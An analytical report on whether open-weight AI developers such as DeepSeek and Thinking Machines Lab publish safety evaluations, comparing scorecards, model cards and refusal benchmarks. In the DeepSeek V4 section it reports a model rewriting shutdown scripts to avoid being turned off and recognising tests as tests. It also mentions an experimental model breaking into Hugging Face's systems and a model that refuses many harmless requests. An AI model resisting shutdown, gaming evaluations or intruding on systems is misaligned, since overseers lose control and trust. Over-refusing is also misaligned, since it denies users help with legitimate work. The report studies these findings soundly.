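|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Closed | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C+ | C |
| Meta | Open | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Closed | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Open | F | C- |
| Z.AI | Open | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | Open | F | D- |
| Mistral | Closed | F | F |

The three companies with the best Risk Assessment grades all keep their flagship models closed, and three of the four with an F release the weights of theirs. Outside the top three, open-weight and closed developers score almost the same. On the institute's scale, where a C is 2 and an F is 0, the four open-weight developers average 0.33 and the two closed developers, xAI and Mistral, average 0.35. With so few companies, the closeness of these averages is partly luck, but there is no sign that keeping a model closed by itself leads a company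 to publish its tests.

The grades for Alibaba and Z.AI illustrate the difference between missing evidence and bad results. Both companies failed Risk Assessment because reviewers found little or nothing to assess, but each earned a C- for Current Harms. One reviewer thought Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than expected. Their models may be reasonably well behaved as released, but the companies have published little that would let an outsider judge the models' dangerous capabilities. Comparing Current Harms grades requires some care because one criterion is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do after publishing its weights.

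The leading closed developers do not set a high standard either. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models that the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's outside testers finished testing only after employees had been using the model widely. xAI had no tests of whether a model could help automate AI research, and one reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in the company's assessment.

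The index has weaknesses. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each criterion, and the institute averaged the results without publishing the individual grades. It had to take the companies' statements as true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its choice of criteria reflects that concern. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, so they may have missed out on credit for tests they had not made public, though Z.AI did answer and still received an F.

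The two scorecards appear to disagree about open-weight developers because they reward different things. IBM can score 95 for transparency without a tampering evaluation, and Casper and colleagues found none in the documents for its Granite 3.3. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that evidence about a model's capabilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures should be kept separate rather than combined into a single safety score. The transparency index illustrates the problem, since a company could lose all five points for risk evaluation and still score 95.

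### Why the counts differ

A company might release a model whose card advertises "advanced reasoning capabilities" and warns that the model may produce harmful text. Its technical report says the model refused 94% of harmful requests, but nobody has tested a modified version. Chae and colleagues' keyword search would count the card as having safety content. Wan and colleagues might award a point for the refusal test, and perhaps another if the company named the risks it had considered. Casper and colleagues' table would show no mention of a tampering evaluation, and the model could hardly meet all four of RAND's criteria. Each of these results would be accurate, because the four assessments measure different things.

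The share of open-weight releases with at least one ordinary safety result remains unknown. It is almost certainly higher than RAND's 3%, because a refusal score is much easier to produce than a full evaluation of modified versions. The 75% from model cards is inflated by cards that match the keyword search but contain no test results, but it is not a firm upper limit, because the search also misses results published elsewhere. Among popular models, the overcount is probably much larger than the undercount. A better count would require reading every document published with each release on a list and recording whether it contains a test, a method and a result.

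The results also depend on what each study counted. RAND counted model families, so a model released in eight sizes counts once. Chae and colleagues counted individual models, and Qwen alone supplied almost a fifth of their sample. Casper and colleagues allowed each organisation one language model, which stops prolific developers from dominating the sample but makes a single release represent everything an organisation publishes. None of them gave more weight to the models with the most dangerous capabilities, although a missing evaluation matters most for those models.

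Both scorecards leave out important open-weight developers. Neither includes Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Z.AI and Stability AI did not reply, and NVIDIA, Microsoft, Baidu and Cohere were among those that declined to take part. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher. If the more secretive companies were more likely to refuse, the average score of 41 is too high for the industry as a whole.

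A company's score may also have little to do with its open models. The transparency index assessed OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, both closed models, so gpt-oss and Gemma did not affect the results. The index also has no question, among its 100, about whether the developer tested a tampered version of its model. An open-weight developer could therefore earn the same points for risk evaluation as a closed developer without running this test, which releasing the weights makes necessary.

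The counts are not fully independent. Stephen Casper worked on both the RAND review and the study of ten language models, and three of that study's authors also worked on the transparency index. The agreement between the counts therefore partly reflects a shared view of what developers should report, though the overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and anyone can check them against the documents. Chae and colleagues, who work mostly at South Korean universities, reached a similarly critical conclusion with a different method.

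### Open weights or the individual developer?

Publication of ordinary safety evaluations depends more on the developer than on whether the model's weights are open. Transparency scores range from 26 to 95 among companies that publish weights and from 14 to over 70 among closed companies, so the two groups largely overlap. The study of model cards supports this, since it covered only open models and the amount of safety content still varied sharply between developers.

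A company's position can also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, placed xAI, Z.AI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba far behind the top three companies and found major gaps in the risk assessments they disclosed. By the following summer, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh overall, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more internal and external evaluations. In the transparency index, however, Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and Mistral lost 37. The questions became harder, which explains some of the decline, but Amazon faced the same change and lost only two points.

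The kind of product may matter too. Midjourney's closed image generator was among the least transparent models in the transparency index, and the open image and video models in Casper and colleagues' review had even less documentation than the language models. Companies that sell to other businesses did much better than the rest. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places in the index, and two of the three have open weights. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effects of size, country, customers and release policy, so we can't tell from these patterns what causes a company to publish more.

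Almost every developer omits tampering evaluations, even though open weights make them necessary. A developer's good record on closed models is a poor predictor of whether it will publish one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both released popular open-weight models, and both received a C+ for Risk Assessment. OpenAI published a paper on what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, while Google's report on Gemma 3 did not mention a tampering evaluation.

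## What did the main releases of 2025 and 2026 disclose?

Release documents for individual models differ more than one would expect from the counts. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and described no safety tests in its model card. Three months later, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model of similar ability. Before the release, it gave four outside organisations early access and tested versions of the model whose refusals it had suppressed. Other developers fall between these two, with safety results that came out months after the weights.

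### DeepSeek-R1 and its late results

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and advertised it as performing on a par with OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest closed models (DeepSeek, 2025). It released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 in *Nature* that September, about eight months after the release.

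During those eight months, according to its own list of release dates, DeepSeek released an update to V3 in March, a new version of R1 in May and V3.1 in August. Someone choosing a DeepSeek model that autumn would have found safety results for a model that the company had already replaced.

The results were still useful. When Casper and colleagues chose their sample in October 2025, R1 was DeepSeek's most downloaded model of that year, so many people were still downloading the original weights. But the results came too late to affect the decision to publish those weights.

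### DeepSeek V4 at release

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, through its own service and as downloadable weights, again under the MIT licence. It came in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with about 284 billion.

The model card from DeepSeek (2026) covers the architecture, the ways to get the model, its intended uses and its training data. It contains no safety tests, red-teaming or misuse assessment. The closest it comes is a privacy passage about removing personal information from the training data. Its entry on acceptable use refers users of the hosted service to DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the model, the entry says, "This repository and the model weights are licensed under the MIT License." That licence forbids almost nothing, so in effect there is no acceptable use policy for downloads.

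The technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is far longer and covers dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the use of software tools. Human graders compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks from 13 industries, without knowing which model had produced which answer. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main programming model, and 52% said yes.

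*DeepSeek-V4* reports no tests of refusals, jailbreaks or hazardous capabilities in its chapters on training data, post-training and evaluation. The data filtering it describes was meant to improve quality, for example by removing machine-generated web pages. The limitations in its conclusion are about engineering: the architecture is complicated, and the team does not fully understand how two of its tricks stabilised training.

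DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning and level with GPT-5.4 in programming contests. These abilities are a reason to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek may have done so privately, and it evidently gave V4 some refusal training, since the model turns down most plainly harmful requests. But anyone deciding in April whether to host or use the model had to find that out for themselves.

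### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned later

On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version, V4 Pro 0813. NVIDIA's listing, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, gives the licence as MIT too. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for, came out fifteen weeks later, on 26 November. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings.

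The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning behaviour that would make a model hard to correct or shut down. It compares V4 Pro 0813 with the April preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro 0813 was less capable of harm than the best open-weight model and the best closed one. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia AI judged that it might lower the knowledge needed for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

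The safeguards did less well in tests by Concordia AI, which ran the model with and without guardrails, the protections that a host can add around a model. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The scores without guardrails are the relevant ones for an open-weight release, because whoever hosts the model can leave the guardrails out.

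Concordia AI found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts, and so avoided being turned off, in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. It also found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test, which makes it hard to know how the model would behave in ordinary use. The shutdown result is consistent with AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), which reported a month earlier that a Chinese safety group had seen DeepSeek's latest model disable software intended to shut it down.

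This is far more than DeepSeek had provided in April, and outside testing is more convincing than a developer's report on itself. But Concordia AI tested the model through an API and does not list retraining among its methods, which is a large gap. Switching off a host's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so the unguarded scores are closer to those of the model as released than to those of the most harmful version someone could make. The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI helped write, calls for more, including full access to the weights.

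The timing repeats what happened with R1. Between August and the end of November, DeepSeek released three more models, including V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and weights under the MIT licence, according to VentureBeat (Franzen, 2026). Concordia AI's results do not cover V4.1-Flash. Concordia AI did find that safety had "improved substantially" since the April preview, which means the preview was less safe. DeepSeek published that preview with no test results, and people who downloaded it can still run it.

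### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. An interval like this could be useful for safety, since outsiders can test the hosted model while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

Moonshot gave a different reason for the wait, saying in its launch announcement that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to "align technical details" (Kimi, 2026). That is understandable for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which few organisations can run. Moonshot also committed to a release date for the weights before outsiders had any chance to test the model. A staged release protects the public only if a bad result in the first stage can delay the second.

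Moonshot also withheld the details of K3's training and evaluations until the technical report. The report seems to include at least some safety evidence, because *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the release posted to Hugging Face, lists a cyber-capability evaluation among the results it summarises. According to the notes, the weights come under Moonshot's own Kimi K3 License rather than the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses.

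### Inkling, a fuller disclosure

Inkling was the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, the company of Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. It has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. It was released on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT. The company announced a smaller model, Inkling-Small, alongside it, but was still testing that model and released it on 30 July.

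Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has a four-paragraph safety section. The company tested the model in everyday use for sycophancy, manipulation and psychological harms such as encouraging a user's delusions, partly through long conversations led by outside red-teamers. For weapons and cyberattacks, it tested what the model knew and how far it could help someone carry out a task. It also tested "refusal-suppressed variants", versions altered to stop refusing requests, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. To assess the risk of losing control of the model, it tested the model's ability to act on its own, deceive strategically and commit sabotage, and found these abilities well below those of the best public models.

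The company concluded that Inkling posed no "risk of material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". It also acknowledged that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play. It advised businesses to put a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard around the model. This is sensible for a business protecting its customers, but it does not stop a malicious user from running the model without a filter.

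Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published sixteen days after Inkling's weights, gives more detail and names the four organisations that tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines Lab's own rules for the model. Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected it was being tested.

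Thinking Machines Lab's internal tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and cyberattacks, and the second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. This pairing is a good design because a model could score perfectly on the harmful prompts by refusing everything. In all three parts, the company found both models comparable to other open-weight models. It also fine-tuned the models to bring out the worst they could do, a kind of study that almost no other developer has reported.

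Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, Thinking Machines Lab based its decision to publish mainly on marginal risk, meaning whether the weights would add to the danger from models that people could already download. It treated a favourable answer as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This test is reasonable for a single release, but it does not account for many small increases in risk adding up, and it uses the models already in circulation as its baseline, however little their developers tested them.

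### How full is Inkling's disclosure?

The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data. He was comparing the card with the system cards of closed models, which can run to hundreds of pages. Inkling's card still appears fuller than DeepSeek's card for V4.

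The card's main fault is that readers cannot check its most important claim. It gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, and it does not explain how the company suppressed them, how much it spent or what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss also had gaps, but it described the hypothetical attacker and reported the retrained model's scores beside those of rival models.

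Apart from the model's name, the safety section of Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) is essentially the same text as Inkling's, down to the description of the remaining risks. The company may well have repeated every test and reached the same conclusion, but the two models differ in ways that matter for misuse. A compressed copy of Inkling needs at least four of NVIDIA's B300 processors, while a compressed Inkling-Small can run on one. The smaller model is also slightly better at the two main programming tests that the cards share, and on a test of adversarial requests it scored 71.6% for safety against Inkling's 78.0%. Readers have to work out from the benchmark tables that the model more people can run is also somewhat easier to misuse.

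The next table covers the same questions for the releases from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines. The answers for the V4 preview come from its model card and the technical report's chapters on data, training and evaluation. Those for V4 Pro 0813 come from Concordia AI's later assessment.

| Question | DeepSeek V4 preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 24 April 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 15 and 30 July 2026 |
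| Licence | MIT | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Safety tests | None reported | Reported 15 weeks later | Reported at release |
| Red-teaming | None reported | By Concordia AI | By outside testers, whom the company named on 31 July |
| Misuse assessment | None reported | Compared with three rival models | Compared with existing open-weight models |
| Tests on a modified model | None reported | None listed, though some tests left out the guardrails | Versions with refusals suppressed, and a fine-tuning study |

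### Refusal scores from a competitor

Thinking Machines' two cards also include safety scores for its competitors' models, a rare side-by-side comparison on two benchmarks. StrongREJECT consists of plainly harmful requests. FORTRESS has one set of harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards and one set of harmless requests to test whether it refuses too much. Higher scores are better in every column. The DeepSeek scores are for the April preview, because the cards came out before its replacement.

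| Model | Weights | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 99.4% | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | Open | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 98.7% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 | Open | 99.4% | 77.3% | 95.4% |
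| Inkling-Small | Open | 98.4% | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| Z.AI GLM-5.2 | Open | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 98.0% | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 97.4% | 32.0% | 99.2% |

The StrongREJECT scores barely distinguish these thirteen models, which all score between 97.4% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ties with Inkling on StrongREJECT, but Inkling scores more than twice as high on the adversarial requests. If DeepSeek had included its StrongREJECT score in the V4 card, the release would have counted as one with a published safety result, and readers would have overestimated the model's safeguards. Developers could easily meet a requirement to publish "a safety evaluation" by reporting a score like this.

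Even the harder benchmark covers only some kinds of request. GLM-5.2 scores 71.3% on the adversarial set, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. How cautious a model looks can therefore depend on which requests its developer chooses to test.

A model should also answer harmless requests. Claude Fable 5 has the best adversarial score by a wide margin, but its 55.1% in the last column suggests that it refused many legitimate questions. DeepSeek's two models answered nearly all the harmless requests, but also many that they should have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 80% on the adversarial set and 98% on the harmless one, which shows that a developer can do fairly well at both.

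Thinking Machines has an interest in the results because it sells access to Inkling, one of the models compared. It still published results that favor its rivals, and MiniMax M2.7 did better than Inkling on both sets of harmful requests. The scores describe only the models as released. They don't show what each developer has disclosed, since a company can train a model to refuse well and publish nothing about it, or report a poor result in full.

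### What separates full disclosure from thin

A developer's country does not explain these differences in disclosure well. The two developers known to have reported worst-case fine-tuning studies, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, are American, but so are Google and Meta. Google's report on Gemma 3 mentioned no tampering evaluation, and Meta published no assessment of its 2025 open-weight models against its own safety framework. DeepSeek, which is not known to have reported such a study, is Chinese, but another Chinese developer, Z.AI, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations. Country may still affect what a company expects regulators and customers to ask for.

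Company size explains even less. Thinking Machines arranged more outside testing for Inkling, its first released model, than some much larger companies have reported for theirs. This weakens the argument that only giant companies can afford such work. But a company that can train a model with 975 billion parameters has substantial funding, so its example gives little idea of what a university group or a ten-person company could manage.

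The better-documented models were not more capable. Inkling has more safety documentation than DeepSeek V4, but V4 Pro scores slightly higher on most of the programming and reasoning benchmarks in Inkling's card. Thinking Machines Lab also cites a composite index on which Inkling scores 41% and V4 Flash 40%.

Developers may disclose the most about models whose capabilities raise the least concern, where disclosure is least needed. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both concluded that their models added little to what was already available. A developer with a reassuring result has good reason to publish it, while one with a worrying result might keep the weights private, or release them without disclosing the tests. Two cases are too few to establish whether this pattern exists.

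Prior practice fits the evidence best, if it includes habits people bring from earlier jobs. Murati came from OpenAI, where safety testing before a major release was routine. The plan for Inkling resembles the one OpenAI had followed for gpt-oss a year earlier, which was to test the model, remove its refusals, compare it with existing open models, and then decide whether to release it. Both companies used the tests in deciding whether to publish the weights, so they had results by release day and a reason to explain them. The published evidence for DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Pro came after the decision to release them.

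On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy under which every model intended for open release must now first be tested without the hosted service's guardrails, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the company follows the policy, it will have safety results before it next releases weights, but it will still decide separately whether to publish those results the same day.

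## Why do developers release weights without publishing evaluations?

A developer that publishes weights without safety results may have run no tests, kept its results private, or decided that no available test was good enough, and the public record doesn't show which. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though it acknowledged that the companies might have tested in private. Some of the companies also sell closed models, so this is not strictly a count of open-weight releases.

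### Tests that stayed private

The best-known case of private testing is DeepSeek's. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the most serious dangers of advanced AI, without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao note in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that details of scope and timing were unavailable. According to a version of the story on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025), which cites one person familiar with the matter, the tests covered offensive hacking and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines. The evidence is thin, but the story is plausible because the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-supported institute, had already warned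 about self-replication in research that covered DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, published the same month, confirmed that the company did some safety testing. According to tech360.tv, the paper described red-teaming based on a framework from Anthropic, in which testers tried to draw harmful speech from the models, and R1 and V3 scored slightly above average on six safety benchmarks. But harmful speech is a very different risk from self-replication, and the paper does not settle whether the frontier tests took place. We also don't know whether DeepSeek ran its reported tests before or after it released R1.

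DeepSeek's December 2026 policy makes more testing likely but does not require the company to publish the results. Liu reports that before DeepSeek releases the weights of a model that matches the leading closed models, it must determine that the safety margin is sufficient and record that finding internally.

### Reasons for keeping results private

Some results are dangerous to publish. A transcript in which a model explains how to fix a failed step in growing a pathogen would help a malicious reader, and so might a jailbreak that still works. But developers can withhold this material and still publish scores. OpenAI published biology scores for a version of gpt-oss that it had retrained to be harmful, and those scores did not teach readers any biology. DeepSeek also withholds much that is not hazardous. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it zero for disclosing its main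 public datasets and for naming its web crawler, which suggests that the company probably has a general habit of disclosing little.

Reputation is a better explanation, at least in China. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, contrasted Chinese companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Chang and Hsiao write that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because they would struggle to win over regulators and investors if their models had a reputation for danger. Investors matter a great deal to Z.AI. According to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion and then announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai.

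Z.AI announced in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.AI's shares fell nearly 4% that day. We can't conclude that investors punished the company for its candour, because an analyst quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* was worried about its losses. The warning also advertised the model's capabilities.

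Chinese developers may also withhold evaluations because they fear tighter regulation. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be open but also secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing means both and has not decided how to balance them. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reports that policy analysts were warning that month that tighter rules might be imminent. A developer that published evidence that its model helps hackers would strengthen the case for restricting such releases. This explanation is an inference, and the companies describe their situation differently. Laboratory leaders told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) that the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from Shanghai's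 World AI Conference.

Legal exposure is also an inferred motive, since a company is unlikely to state it publicly. A document showing that a developer knew what its model could do and released it anyway would help anyone who later sued. The same would be true in the United States.

### Tests that nobody ran

Developers release models quickly, and careful testing takes time. The China AI News Digest (2026) carried a report of nine major model releases in the last two weeks of April 2026, when DeepSeek released its V4 preview. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Z.AI's releases of GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. At that rate, a developer that spent three months testing a model would sometimes finish after releasing the next one. But a fast schedule doesn't justify doing no testing. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and publicly cited safety as the reason,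 which no Chinese laboratory had done before, according to Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI.

Delaying a release also has disadvantages. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines. A free release can also make an obscure laboratory known, though the laboratory may lose money on it. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that Moonshot technicians said their research team favoured openness for what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models; neither reason concerns safety.

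Money and chips are also scarce. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China, and several people they met argued that American chip controls leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. These people have an interest in saying this because they want the controls lifted, but the argument is reasonable for expensive tests such as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Cybersecurity tests require someone to build and maintain realistic networks to attack. Biology tests need specialists to write and grade the questions, and a trial with human novices also needs volunteers and supervision.

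A shortage of chips cannot explain the absence of small tests, though, because sending a few hundred harmful requests to a finished model takes very little compute compared with training it. Thinking Machines Lab ran two such benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 and published the scores, so DeepSeek could have done the same. If DeepSeek ran them, it did not publish the results.

The size of safety teams is harder to document. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, only in October 2026, though the company may have had people doing the work before. The tasks given to safety staff may matter more than their number. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, and that the authorities care mainly about whether a model's output follows state content rules. A team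 set up to satisfy those authorities would test for forbidden speech but might never test whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

Customers do not seem to ask for evaluations either. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the safety content of its card, which suggests that a developer gains few users by publishing results. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes DeepSeek's weak protections to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. This is an outsider's interpretation of motive, and the evidence does not require it. Google and Meta also leave out tampering evaluations, and ordinary commercial incentives would explain the behavior of all three companies.

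### Do good enough methods exist?

Tampering evaluations have no standard form, and Casper and colleagues suggest that some developers may be waiting for better techniques. Tests of behaviour can also be unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on one measure of this awareness, the highest of any model tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A developer could reasonably doubt the value of a good result on such a test.

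But many usable evaluation methods are public, including in China. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication, and adds 17 complex scenarios to an existing hacking benchmark. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, added frontier risks to its own safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also invites companies to register for its assessments, so they do not have to run the tests themselves (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI published a worked example of evaluating modified models in August 2025. Developers can report results from imperfect methods with caveats, so the methods' flaws do not explain releasing a model with no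 results at all.

The most likely explanation for a missing evaluation depends on the kind of test. Most large developers probably run refusal and jailbreak tests, because these cost little and companies that train models to refuse need to check that the training worked. If those results are missing, the developer probably left them unpublished out of secrecy or indifference. Tampering evaluations are expensive, unstandardised and unrewarded, and most developers have probably never done a serious one. Only the developers' internal records could confirm either explanation.

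### What developers promised

Governments had agreed on little about regulating advanced AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed, and instead sought promises from companies at a series of international summits. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The signatories with open-weight models include Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

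The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text does not require companies to publish test results for each model, so a signatory could test a model, withhold the results under the exception and claim to have complied.

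In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated equivalent voluntary commitments. They cover 17 companies, according to China Daily, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. The companies pledged to red-team their models and disclose how they manage safety, which again is not the same as disclosing the test results.

| Developer | Signed | What had appeared by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
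| OpenAI | Seoul | A safety framework, and a worst-case study of gpt-oss at release |
| Google | Seoul | A safety framework, but no tampering evaluation in the Gemma 3 report |
| Meta | Seoul | A safety framework, but no public assessment of its 2025 open models against it |
| Mistral | Seoul | A framework for moderating inputs, and an F for risk assessment from outside reviewers |
| Z.AI | Both | An open-weight risk framework in 2026, and a delay to test GLM-5.3 |
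| DeepSeek | China | Results for R1 after eight months, a commissioned assessment of V4 Pro 0813, and a risk policy |
| Alibaba | China | A companion filter for Qwen, and an F for risk assessment |

The companies kept the promise to publish frameworks better than the promise of transparency, but the frameworks are uneven. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with fuller ones but finds that such frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also links the improvement to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the Seoul promise may explain only part of it.

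Signing the May 2024 commitments is a weak predictor of what a developer will publish. OpenAI and Mistral both signed but are at opposite ends of the table. Thinking Machines Lab, which did not exist at the time, has disclosed more about its open-weight models than most signatories.

### The argument that everyone can test

A better defence than any of these excuses is that releasing weights lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). A company reporting on its own model has a stake in the results, and it can choose the tests and leave out embarrassing ones. A rival, university or foreign government that has the weights can run its own tests and publish the results.

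Closed models can obstruct this kind of work. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the commercial American models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model.

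Open weights probably let the public learn more about a model in the long run than a developer's report would. But outsiders can test the model only after its release, when a bad result can no longer stop it. DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* that open release "introduces potential risks of misuse", but could only advise developers who use open models to add their own safety measures, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

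The argument also depends on someone doing the testing. Even with permission to test, few organisations have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. Outsiders also start with less knowledge than the developer, which knows what it filtered from the training data and still has earlier versions of the model. They may spend months rediscovering a weakness that the developer's staff had already written down.

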